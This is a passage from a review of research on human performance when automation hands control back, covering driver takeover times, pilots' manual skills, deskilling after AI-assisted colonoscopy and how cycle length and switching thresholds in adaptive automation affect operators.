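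For the first ten seconds, the drivers made few steering corrections and the car hardly drifted. Corrections and drifting both increased sharply between 10 and 15 seconds, and settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. Measurements from the first ten seconds alone would have suggested excellent lane keeping, even though the drivers had barely begun to steer.

At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 85 metres in the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds and about 1,250 metres in 40 seconds.

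Drivers' gaze depended on why the automation had switched off. When it switched off after a regular six-minute period, drivers looked at the road fairly steadily from the start. When it switched off because they were looking away, their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues concluded that people resume control better when they expect to. However, distraction could also explain the difference, since the second kind of handback always happened while drivers were looking away. The difference in lane keeping was not statistically significant.

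The 40 seconds need some care for other reasons too:

- Merat and colleagues compared drivers with their own later performance, and not with uninterrupted manual driving, so their figure has the same weakness as the automation deficit.
- The automation gave no request to take over. Eriksson suggests that this may explain part of the slow recovery.
- The sample is smaller than it looks. The paper reports 46 participants, missing data for 12 of them, and results for 37, which does not add up. The statistics for the five-second slices imply between 20 and 26 drivers.

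Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, got a similar result when drivers received a clear request to take over. Their 20 drivers answered trivia questions on a tablet in a University of Iowa simulator, and usually had 5, 10 or 30 seconds' notice. After physically taking over, they needed 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal driving. The Leeds result is closer to this than it first appears, because Merat and colleagues measured from the moment the automation switched off. Their drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control, so stabilising it took roughly another 20 to 30 seconds.

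The Iowa figure may be somewhat too long because Schwarz and colleagues averaged lane position over a running window of 15 seconds. A two-second swerve affects that average for much longer than two seconds.

Unlike the Leeds study, Eriksson's thesis includes a comparison with manual driving. He compared the first 20 seconds after each takeover by the same 26 drivers with a fully manual drive. The drivers kept their place in the lane about as well as in manual driving, whether or not they had been reading. But they turned the wheel significantly more, and were still doing so when the 20 seconds ended. Manual driving normally involves many small corrections, and larger movements suggest that drivers are working harder. So the transition took extra effort for at least 20 seconds, even for drivers who chose when to take over.

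### What the driver was doing meanwhile

In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, holding a magazine, looking at it or thinking about an article could each have delayed the drivers who were reading. Shi and Bengler (2022) tried to separate these three effects in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, a meta-analysis of level 3 experiments.

Each delay is expressed as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. If individual takeover times have a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, a d of 0.6 is a delay of 0.9 seconds.

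Having to put something down first delayed the takeover, with an effect size of 0.63 across 11 studies. Tasks that required looking had an effect size of 0.33 compared with tasks that did not, across nine studies. The kind of thinking a task required had the smallest effect. Shi and Bengler coded which mental resources each task uses, such as spatial thinking, inner speech or deliberate recall, and compared them with what driving needs. By this measure, Tetris is quite similar to driving and listening to music is not. Tasks less similar to driving delayed the takeover more, but the effect size was only 0.10 across 22 studies.

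The order makes sense given what a driver can do before putting the task away. A driver listening to music can already watch the traffic, and can start thinking about driving as soon as the request comes. A driver with a laptop on their knees can also start thinking about driving then, but cannot steer until they move the laptop.

Individual experiments support the idea that drivers take over more slowly when their hands are occupied. In Marberger's study, on real roads in a car with simulated automation, drivers took 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation after reading a printed magazine and 3.5 seconds after playing Tetris on the mounted screen. Drivers who had been feeling for an object in a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds, because most of them had to turn around first. Zeeb compared reading on a handheld tablet with reading on a mounted one. Holding the tablet delayed drivers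 by 0.55 seconds when they had to steer and 0.2 seconds when they had to brake, which they could do with their feet.

The evidence on mental load is mixed. In the studies that Jarosch and colleagues reviewed, a demanding game of twenty questions had no significant effect on the speed or quality of the takeover, and in one experiment drivers who were on the phone braked faster than drivers who were doing nothing, possibly because a task can keep people awake. In two experiments led by Jarosch, drivers did either a quiz or a monotonous monitoring task. The groups did not differ after 25 minutes in the first experiment, but after 50 minutes in the second, the monitoring group looked at the road 0.33 seconds later and braked 0.62 seconds later than the quiz group.

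Shi and Bengler found in their meta-analysis that people with an active task took back control more slowly on average than people who were only monitoring, with an effect of 0.66. The meta-analysis covers only takeover time, so it cannot show which tasks lead to worse driving afterwards.

People also sometimes continue what they are doing after a request to take over. In an experiment by Wandtner, drivers earned money for each text they finished typing on a mounted tablet, and the request came when they had only a few characters left. They continued with about 70% of the texts and took over with one hand on the wheel. The delay came more from the reward than from any difficulty in switching tasks.

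### Simulators and real roads

Eriksson repeated the drive without the magazine on two English motorways, with 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S. The median takeover time was 3.1 seconds, compared with 4.6 in the simulator, and the slowest driver took 15.4 seconds. People may be quicker when the danger is real, but the Tesla drivers had also had extra training and could take over with a lever or pedal instead of a touch screen. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference is due to the road.

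Eriksson concluded that simulators are valid for studying such differences, though not for measuring exact times, because times from the simulator and the road correlated at 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and two sorted lists with a similar shape almost always correlate strongly. There is some better evidence for urgent takeovers. Jarosch and colleagues cite a comparison by Gold in which drivers took about as long on a test track as in a simulator.

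A bigger problem is that drivers in these studies expect to take over, even on real roads. Google's professional test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond to 272 failures on public roads, according to a company report that Eriksson cites, but watching for failures was their job. Eriksson's own drivers got a request every 30 to 45 seconds, both in the simulator and in the Tesla. In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions, and drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. They were also about half a second faster when they could see a request coming. Someone who gets a takeover request for the first time in months is likely to be slower than the published averages.

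Most experiments also provide little evidence of how well people drive after taking over. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies. All reported takeover times, but only nine reported the time left before a collision, and eight reported how many drivers crashed. Yet Zhang and colleagues note that several experiments found fast but dangerous takeovers, with hard braking or abrupt steering, when drivers had little time or a heavy mental load.

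## How manual performance suffers after a handback

The drivers in the Leeds and Iowa simulators steered badly after taking over, but within a minute they were driving normally again, so they still had the skill. Their loss was temporary and ended once they had caught up with the traffic and got used to the wheel. In a lasting loss, the skill itself has faded through disuse, and the person needs practice to get it back. Bainbridge expected operators to suffer from both kinds of loss.

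### Telling the losses apart

A single measurement right after a handback cannot separate a temporary loss from a lasting one. In a hypothetical example, an air traffic controller took 2.7 seconds per decision before automation. After a year with it, the first decision after a handback took 4.2 seconds, and the times leveled off at 3.2 seconds after ten minutes of manual work.

temporary loss = 4.2 − 3.2 = 1.0 seconds

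lasting loss = 3.2 − 2.7 = 0.5 seconds

The transition cost and the automation deficit would both exclude the lasting loss, because this controller would now need 3.2 seconds even when working by hand all day.

To find a lasting loss in manual performance, researchers need to measure it before the automation is introduced and for a while after it stops. If recovery takes weeks rather than minutes, the person is probably relearning the skill. A comparison group that never used the automation also helps, because equipment and working conditions can change in the meantime.

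Another option is to test manual skill separately. In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether pairs of aircraft were on course for a conflict, and examined whether this skill predicted how well they responded when automation failed. Someone who does well on such a test but badly after a handback probably still has the skill but has lost track of the situation.

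### Missed conflicts in air traffic control

In a later experiment, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour periods and keep planes from coming too close to each other. For half of the students, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one of the planes 1,000 feet higher. For the other half, it only highlighted planes at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to work out which pairs would actually come too close and then intervene. In both groups, the automation missed 6 of the 30 conflicts without warning, and the students had to notice and resolve them.

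Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, though they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. The delay is in the direction the lumberjack meta-analysis would predict, but losing track may not explain all of it. The students with less automation had been resolving the other 24 conflicts themselves, so they got much more practice. They also intervened more often when there was no conflict, so they may have been more ready to act. The 12.1 seconds is a difference between two degrees of automation, so it does not show how either compares with uninterrupted manual work.

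The experiment's comparisons of students with themselves are more informative about temporary losses, because a student who does worse when more tired than usual has not lost the skill in the last few minutes. Every three minutes the simulation paused, and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. For each missed conflict, the researchers averaged the last two ratings before it and compared them with the same student's average for the whole session.

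| One point above the student's own average | Odds of resolving a missed conflict | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 1.75 times lower | no significant effect |
| Fatigue | 1.40 times lower | no significant effect |
| Trust | 1.36 times higher | no significant effect |
| Engagement | no significant effect | no significant effect |

If a student normally resolves 80% of missed conflicts, one extra point of workload lowers the odds of resolving one from 4 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, or 70%. Workload and fatigue tended to rise together, and the researchers analysed them separately, so it is unclear how much each matters by itself.

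The degree of automation did not change these relationships. A statistical model that let them differ between the two groups predicted performance no better than one that did not. Some effects appeared in only one group when the researchers analysed the groups separately, but this is weak evidence of a real difference, given the result of the combined test. For example, an extra point of workload also slowed students by 5.76 seconds in the group with less automation.

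The findings about trust and fatigue are also less secure than the table suggests. An earlier experiment by the same group, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), used the same higher degree of automation and got different results. Students responded more slowly when their trust rose, unless they trusted the automation less than most. Extra fatigue made the least tired students faster, and workload had no effect. None of these results replicated in 2025. Griffiths and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without having tested it, that rising trust may help when it means a person has learned to predict what the automation will do.

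### Correcting too strongly

The students in these experiments could make few errors other than responding late, missing a conflict or raising a false alarm. In other tasks, people who have just taken over also overcorrect, neglect a second task, or act on an outdated understanding of the situation.

Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, studied steering corrections in a real car on a test track. They changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so that turning the steering wheel 30 degrees turned the road wheels 15 degrees instead of 2. This imitated a car's sharper response to steering at high speed, which a driver might face if the car had sped up while driving itself.

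In the procedure Kubota (2016) describes for Stanford News, the 22 drivers repeatedly drove a 15-second course with one lane change, and after each run the car drove itself back to the start. They made four runs with normal steering, ten with altered steering and six with normal steering again. The drivers knew about the steering change and could try out the wheel on the straight before the lane change. They still wobbled as they corrected for turning too much or too little, although nobody missed the lane change. When the normal steering ratio returned, they turned the wheel too little at first.

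This second round of errors is good evidence of a temporary loss. The drivers had adapted to the sensitive wheel and had to undo the adaptation. If they had merely been out of practice, normal steering should not have caused them trouble again after ten more runs. Drivers needed no adjustment period when Russell and colleagues changed the steering torque, which determines how heavy the wheel feels. So a handback may be harder when the same movement has a different effect than when it only takes a different amount of force.

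The change in steering ratio was large, and the car drove itself only briefly between runs, so the experiment shows the effect of changed conditions rather than of a long time out of the loop. It also shows that a warning is not always enough, because drivers who know the steering has changed may still need to learn the new movements through practice.

### Neglecting a second task

An operator who concentrates on a task that automation has just handed back may have less attention for other tasks. *When automation fails* (Stasch and Mack, 2025) studied this trade-off with 48 people in a simple flight simulation. The main task was to keep a moving cursor in the centre of a square with a joystick. Participants also had to watch gauges, answer radio calls and manage fuel. They did the main task by hand, with reliable automation, or with automation that failed half the time.

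The experiment also rewarded different ways of dividing attention. Participants scored higher if they switched between tasks less in stormy weather, when the cursor had priority, and more in good weather, when all the tasks were equally important. Psychologists call these stable cognitive control, which helps people ignore distractions, and flexible cognitive control, which helps them react to something new.

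In the first two seconds after a takeover, participants kept the cursor about 0.4 standard deviations closer to the centre under stable control than under flexible control. But under stable control they responded to fewer gauge signals (4.7 on average, compared with 5.4), answered fewer radio calls, and let fuel levels drift about a third further from the target.

The figures for the other tasks cover whole trials, including those without automation, where participants also neglected these tasks. The neglect therefore came from their priorities, and the handback did not measurably add to it. An operator who responds to a handback by putting one task first would probably neglect the others to a similar degree.

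Participants controlled the cursor no worse with unreliable automation than when they worked by hand throughout. Stasch and Mack think this may be because the task demanded constant attention and people knew they might have to take over at any moment.

### Acting on an outdated picture

Airline pilots have years of practice, but much of it is with automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how this had affected 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of about 17,800 flight hours, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. In a NASA simulator, they tested flying by hand separately from the mental work of keeping track of the flight.

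To test hand-flying, pilots flew with the autopilot off, and on some flights also without the flight director, which shows the pilot what control movements to make. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised without both. During the arrival, the pilots still did not stray from their assigned course, speed or altitude significantly more often than with the autopilot on. They had more trouble when they had to break off the landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, compared with 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's text and table differ on which condition was worse.

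The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and shows the plane's position on a map. The pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and charts, which none of them had practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

Most of the serious errors happened because pilots lost track of what should happen next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then did not descend to it. Four did not set the new course for the final approach and ended up at least two nautical miles too far east. Six did not fly the published heading after breaking off the landing.

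Pilots also trusted instruments that had begun giving wrong readings. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the cockpit's failure alerts and made the pilot's altimeter lag behind the real altitude. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked another altimeter, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became wrong, as also happened before the handback on Air France 447, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, eight of them at least four times.

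Casner and colleagues think these mental skills had faded because some pilots stopped following the flight when the computer was navigating. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 20% of their answers with the computer and 5% without it. Those who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56).

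With 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation doesn't establish a cause, because a less attentive pilot might both daydream more and make more errors without having lost any skill. The study had no comparison group and no measurements from before the pilots used automation. It didn't test whether the errors would disappear after a few flights with the beacons, so some of the trouble may have been temporary. The pilots were also flying to an airport that was new to most of them, with a copilot told not to point out mistakes.

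A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe, gives more direct evidence of lasting loss. The researchers trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at the mental work of recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. However, these pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas an airline pilot can keep practising the mental work by checking what the computer does.

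Hand-flying skills can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) describes a test in which 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach without automation. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Casner and colleagues counted only fairly large errors, such as being more than 10 knots off the assigned speed. Their findings do not necessarily contradict these, because a pilot can be noticeably rusty and stay within those limits.

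### Colonoscopy without AI

Doctors who use AI might also lose skill, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that had measured such a loss. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined how well doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopy, then used it on some days and not on others. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for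 the patients' age and sex.

Several other things could have caused at least part of the drop:

- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from the waiting list. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have differed in ways that the researchers did not record.
- The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking. As Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out, this can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.
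- The largest drops were at the two centres with the highest rates to begin with. Unusually high rates tend to fall anyway.
- Most of the drop came from a few doctors. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not statistically significant.

When doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was no higher than the rate before AI was introduced. Perhaps the doctors had become less careful and the AI partly made up for it. But the result would be the same if adenomas had become rarer among the patients.

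Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors had probably not lost their skill in the usual sense. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Such a skill seems unlikely to fade in three months, when they were still working without AI on many days. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That effect might disappear once they got used to working without it again.

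*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) used a design better suited to finding a lasting loss. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

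| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study cannot rule out a moderate loss. These doctors had also gained nothing from the AI and may have paid little attention to it.

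Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop might have disappeared once the AI was gone. Their study cannot confirm this because it included no colonoscopies without AI during the second phase. They also averaged results over the whole third phase, which could hide a brief dip at the start.

A Japanese team led by Okumura followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their work without AI, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the team included developers of the AI system, and ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a loss of skill. To tell whether doctors lost no skill or learning hid the loss, a trial would have to test them without AI, both during the months when they use it and repeatedly after its removal, and compare them with colleagues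 who never had it.

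## How often control changes hands

People can lose both skill and awareness while a machine does their work. Giving the work back more often may limit this loss, but each handback has its own transition cost. An operator who takes over every minute may spend much of that minute recovering. Taking over only once an hour makes these recoveries rare but gives the operator more time to lose track of the task.

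An automation cycle is one period of automatic control followed by one period of manual control. In US Navy research on adaptive automation in the early 1990s, a short cycle meant ten minutes of each. Other researchers have used periods as short as 15 seconds each.

A fairly short period of manual work can restore much of the ability to notice automation failures that people lose during a long automatic period. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, describes an experiment in which people had three tasks in a simulated flight. One task was automated for 40 minutes, people then did all three by hand for ten minutes, and the same task was automated for another 40. During the first 40 minutes, people noticed fewer and fewer of the automation's failures. After the manual period they noticed about as many as at the start, and then got worse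 again at about the same rate.

One handback in 90 minutes seems a small burden for the gain in monitoring, but that gain is weak evidence of how well people took over. A rest or a change of activity might have had some of the same effect.

### A simple model of the cost

Suppose that people perform worse for the first 40 seconds after every handback, which is about how long drivers in the Leeds simulator needed to settle, and normally after that. Then

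impaired share of manual time = 40 seconds / length of the manual period

For a 60-second manual period the share is 40/60, or two-thirds. For a ten-minute period it is 40/600, or about 7%. If the manual period is shorter than 40 seconds, the automation takes over again before people recover. The table applies this to an hour in which automatic and manual periods are equally long.

| Length of each period | Handbacks per hour | Impaired time per hour | Impaired share of manual time |
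|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 120 | 30 minutes | 100% |
| 30 seconds | 60 | 30 minutes | 100% |
| 60 seconds | 30 | 20 minutes | 67% |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 2 minutes | 7% |

By this reckoning, a designer who wants to keep the impaired share below 10% needs manual periods of nearly seven minutes.

The model leaves out how much worse people perform during the 40 seconds. In the model, people also need as long to recover after 15 seconds away from the task as after an hour, which seems unlikely.

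### Ten-minute periods

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991) reports the most detailed test of ten-minute periods. The 24 participants, none of them pilots, performed three tasks much like those in Stasch and Mack's flight simulation: tracking a drifting symbol with a joystick, resetting gauges and managing fuel.

After five minutes of practice, participants completed four 30-minute sessions over two days. In each session, they did every task by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for the next ten, and did every task by hand again for the last ten. Each of three six-person groups had a different task automated. The fourth group had no automation and spent the middle ten minutes on an unrelated reaction-time test.

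Automating one task improved people's performance on the other two by about 12.5%, averaged over the measures, even though they also had to watch the automated task and count its small deviations. But the benefit was statistically reliable only in the first session. With practice, people got better at doing all the tasks by hand but hardly improved when one was automated.

Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant cost after the return to manual control:

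| Measure | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 135.4 | 127.9 |
| Time to reset a gauge | 3.79 s | 3.47 s |
| Gauge faults detected | 86.2% | 83.1% |
| Error in fuel level | 464 | 443 |

Three of the four measures even improved slightly. Morrison used a similar experiment to derive the guideline that relatively short cycles do not harm manual skills.

The result is good evidence against a large drop in performance that lasts for most of the ten minutes, but much weaker evidence against a brief one, because each score is an average over the whole period. If tracking error had been 50% higher for the first 40 seconds, the ten-minute average would have risen by only 50% × 40/600, or 3.3%.

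Practice could easily have hidden a rise of that size, since the second manual period always came after the first. The researchers could have used the group without automation to measure how much people improve through practice alone, but they thought this unnecessary once they had found no transition cost. The averages in the table also cover all 24 people, although only six of them had just taken back any given task from the automation. When the researchers plotted the groups separately, they still saw no consistent drop.

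The simple model predicts a transition cost too small for the experiment to detect, so the results are equally consistent with the model and with no cost at all.

### Periods of a minute or less

The model predicts much larger costs for very short cycles, which can occur in practice. During the Gulf War, pilots reportedly often spent less than 30 seconds over a target, and handed other tasks to the automation while they concentrated on their weapons. In *Pilot Performance and Preference for Cycles of Automation in Adaptive Function Allocation*, Scallen, Duley and Hancock (1994) looked for the shortest cycle that pilots could accept.

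*Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation* (1995), by the same three researchers, Scallen, Hancock and Duley, gives the fullest results. Six pilots, averaging about 3,700 flight hours, sat in a mock cockpit and did three tasks much like those in the Navy research. They managed fuel and monitored the gauges without automation throughout, while the tracking task alternated between automatic and manual control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The three intervals and three levels of tracking difficulty made nine conditions of five minutes each.

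The pilots tracked best with the shortest periods, and their error was significantly lower with 15-second periods than with 60-second periods. The length of the periods made no difference to the other two tasks. The tracking result is the opposite of what the model predicts. If pilots needed 40 seconds to recover, they would have spent all of their manual time recovering with 15-second periods, but only two-thirds of it with 60-second periods.

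Scallen and colleagues then looked only at the first 15 seconds after each handback and found that tracking error did not depend on the length of the periods. With 15-second periods, those 15 seconds are the entire manual period. The extra error with longer periods must therefore have built up after the first 15 seconds, when pilots should have been improving according to the model.

There are at least two possible explanations, though the experiment tested neither. The automation may have left the cursor close to its target, so that each manual period began with a small error that then grew. Something similar happened in Leeds, where the car hardly drifted at first. Alternatively, the pilots may have concentrated on tracking right after a handback and then turned to the other tasks. There is a hint of this in the first 15 seconds, when pilots tended to manage fuel worse if tracking was harder,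 but the trend just missed statistical significance (p = .059). There was no such trend over the whole five-minute trials, but those averages include the automatic periods, when the pilots did not have to track.

It is also unclear which part of the cycle mattered, because manual and automatic periods always had the same length. Pilots with 15-second periods spent less time away from tracking before each handback, but also less time tracking before their next rest, and either could have helped them. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to vary the length of one period and hold the other constant, for example by comparing 15 and 60 seconds of manual control after the same 60 seconds of automation.

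The paper's abstract concludes that excessively short cycles disrupt performance. The tracking errors fit that conclusion poorly, but the pilots' reports fit it somewhat better. Pilots tended to report the most mental effort (p = .08) and time pressure (p = .06) with 15-second periods, though neither trend reached the usual .05 threshold. Of the five pilots who fully answered the final questionnaire, three said they could not track at their best immediately after an automatic period. Scallen and colleagues suggest that the pilots tracked better with short periods because they worked harder.

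The simple model probably fails because it uses a fixed recovery time. The Leeds drivers had often been out of the loop for six minutes, and a pilot who has been away for 15 seconds has much less to catch up on. If recovery instead took a third as long as the preceding automatic period, the pilots would need 5, 10 and 20 seconds, and a third of their manual time would be impaired whatever the length of the periods. This would bring the model closer to the data, but it still wouldn't explain why error was higher with longer periods.

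Tracking is also unusually easy to take back, because a pilot can see how far the cursor is from the target and needs to know almost nothing about the previous minute. An air traffic controller who takes over a busy sector needs to know which planes are climbing and what instructions they have received. A 15-second cycle could therefore be unworkable for the controller even if it is harmless for the pilot.

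### Effort without a drop in performance

*Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) reports a similar gap between effort and performance. Forty people worked on a simulated flight for 20 minutes while the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control every five minutes. Their pupils, which widen with mental effort, were larger in the 30 seconds after a switch than in the 30 seconds before it, but their performance did not change measurably.

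Rowan concluded that a switch can raise workload for up to 30 seconds. The burst of effort may have been shorter, because a few seconds of high effort can raise a 30-second average. The analysis also combined switches in both directions, so it does not show how much of the extra effort came from handbacks.

The drivers in Eriksson's study, who received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, also stayed in their lane but worked harder at the wheel. People can apparently make up for frequent switching by working harder, at least for a few minutes and when they expect it. They would have less effort to spare in an emergency or at the end of a long shift.

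Frequent switching can also leave people unsure who is in control. Fifteen of Rowan's 40 participants did not immediately notice when automatic tracking was on, despite six cues and practice with the simulation. Failing to notice that automation has taken over mostly wastes effort, but failing to notice a handback leaves nobody doing the task.

Reinerman-Jones, Taylor and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive automation as a task switching and task congruence challenge*, drew on research on task switching, which measures how much performance suffers when people change from one task to another. They found that switching the automation on and off made performance worse when demand was high and better when demand was low. At low demand, the changes of control may have kept people alert, much as the quiz kept Jarosch's drivers faster than the monotonous monitoring task did.

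This is a problem for adaptive automation, which usually steps in when people are busy, the worst time for a switch. However, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues also found that people performed better with more automation at every level of demand. A busy operator may therefore still gain overall if the automation stays on long enough to make up for the switch.

The effects of automation also depend on more than its timing. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied how much of the main task the computer did and how much of the time it did it. The level of automation had more influence on awareness and main-task performance, while the timing had more influence on perceived workload and performance on a secondary task. Adjusting the timing may therefore improve an operator's workload considerably without improving awareness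 much.

### When handbacks trigger more switching

Parasuraman, Scallen and Rowan all switched control on a fixed schedule. A real adaptive system would more likely switch control in response to the operator. In a research letter for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins give poor performance and high workload as examples of triggers. A handback can cause both, so it may trigger the next switch. Scallen and colleagues warned that control could then oscillate between pilot and machine.

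For example, using invented numbers on a workload scale from 0 to 100, a system might take over tracking when the pilot's workload rises above 70 and give it back when workload falls below 50. In calm conditions, the pilot has a workload of 60 when doing everything by hand, and automatic tracking lowers it by 20 points.

1. A busy spell pushes the pilot's workload to 80, and the system takes over tracking.
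2. The busy spell ends. Workload falls to 60 − 20 = 40, and the system gives tracking back.
3. The pilot should now be at 60, between the two thresholds. But getting back into the task temporarily adds 15 points, which makes 75.
4. The system takes over again, workload falls to 40, and the loop continues from step 2.

From step 2 on, the flight is no longer demanding, and each switch leads to the next. A pilot might reasonably turn the system off.

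Separate thresholds for taking over and giving back are a partial safeguard. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, used them in a US Army simulation, where the system automates a task when workload is too high and returns one to the pilot when it is too low. The gap between the thresholds has to be at least as large as the swing in workload that switching produces. In the example, workload swings by 35 points, from 40 to 75, but the gap is only 20. A gap of 35 points would prevent the loop, but the pilot would get help later, get control back later, or both.

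Vogl and colleagues' system also calculates the operator's workload instead of measuring it, based on the combination of tasks in progress and using the same modelling software as Rowan. This calculation leaves out the effort of switching unless someone adds it, as Rowan did after seeing the pupil data. Leaving it out prevents the loop in the example, because the system would calculate the pilot's workload as 60 after the handback, but it would do so even if the pilot were struggling. Vogl and colleagues still list how long a task should stay automated as an open question.

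### A minimum time between switches

Scallen and colleagues proposed a simpler safeguard called a moratorium. After control of a task changes hands, the system must wait a minimum time before changing it again. In the example, a minimum of 60 seconds would give the extra 15 points time to fade. The pilot's score would be 60 when the system was next allowed to act, so control would not change hands again.

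The rule requires a wait after both takeovers and handbacks, but only the wait after a handback stops control from repeatedly changing hands. If the system had to wait only after taking over, the pilot would get tracking back less often but would still reach 75 each time and lose tracking again.

The same wait could do harm if a real emergency began ten seconds after a handback, because the system could not help for another 50 seconds. An exception could let the pilot ask for help at any time, though an overloaded pilot may not think to ask.

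Scallen and colleagues recommended the rule only for changes within a single task. A system that shares several tasks with the pilot could follow it and still keep the pilot busy, by returning the tracking and taking over the fuel, then returning the fuel and taking over the gauges. They also suggested letting automation manage the fuel just after the pilot resumes tracking. This might reduce the fuel errors they saw then, but it would add another handback soon afterwards.

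Another way to limit switching is to divide the task between the human and the automation. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* gives the example of low-level flight in which automation holds the height while the pilot steers left and right. The pilot stays involved without regular changes of control, but gets no practice at holding height, still has to monitor the automation, and would have to take over if it failed.

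Scallen and colleagues did not test their minimum interval or say how long it should be. To stop the loop, the interval has to be longer than the operator's recovery time, which depends on the task, how long the automation has been running, and probably whether the operator had any warning. Half a minute might be enough for a pilot who takes back control of a cursor. Operators at the process plants Bainbridge described might come in a quarter of an hour or more before taking over, so a minimum interval of one minute would not give them time to catch up.

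## How abruptly control changes hands

A minimum interval between switches gives operators time to recover from one handback before the next. Designers can also make each handback less abrupt. Abruptness depends on at least three things: how much warning the person gets, how much control passes at once, and whether the person or the system starts the change. A car that beeps ten seconds before a handback and waits for the driver to take the wheel differs in at least two of these ways, and possibly all three, from one that suddenly switches itself off.

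### Why drivers with more time act later

The time budget is how long a person has to act after the warning. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on level 3 driving and compared the budgets researchers gave drivers with the drivers' takeover times. In one experiment they list, by Wu, drivers travelled at 60 km/h and had one of four budgets. The table's last column is the budget minus the takeover time.

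| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left after the first input |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

With 11 seconds of warning, drivers first acted 1.4 seconds later than with 3 seconds, but they still had 6.6 more seconds left. This gave them time to look around before choosing whether to brake or change lanes, and to do either more gently.

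Drivers given more time to take over don't always use it. In Wu's experiment, they acted slightly sooner with 15 seconds than with 11, and in Clark and Feng's, they were also a little faster when they had more time. In Huang and Pitts's experiment, response times were almost the same with 4 seconds available (1.75 seconds) as with 7 (1.79 seconds).

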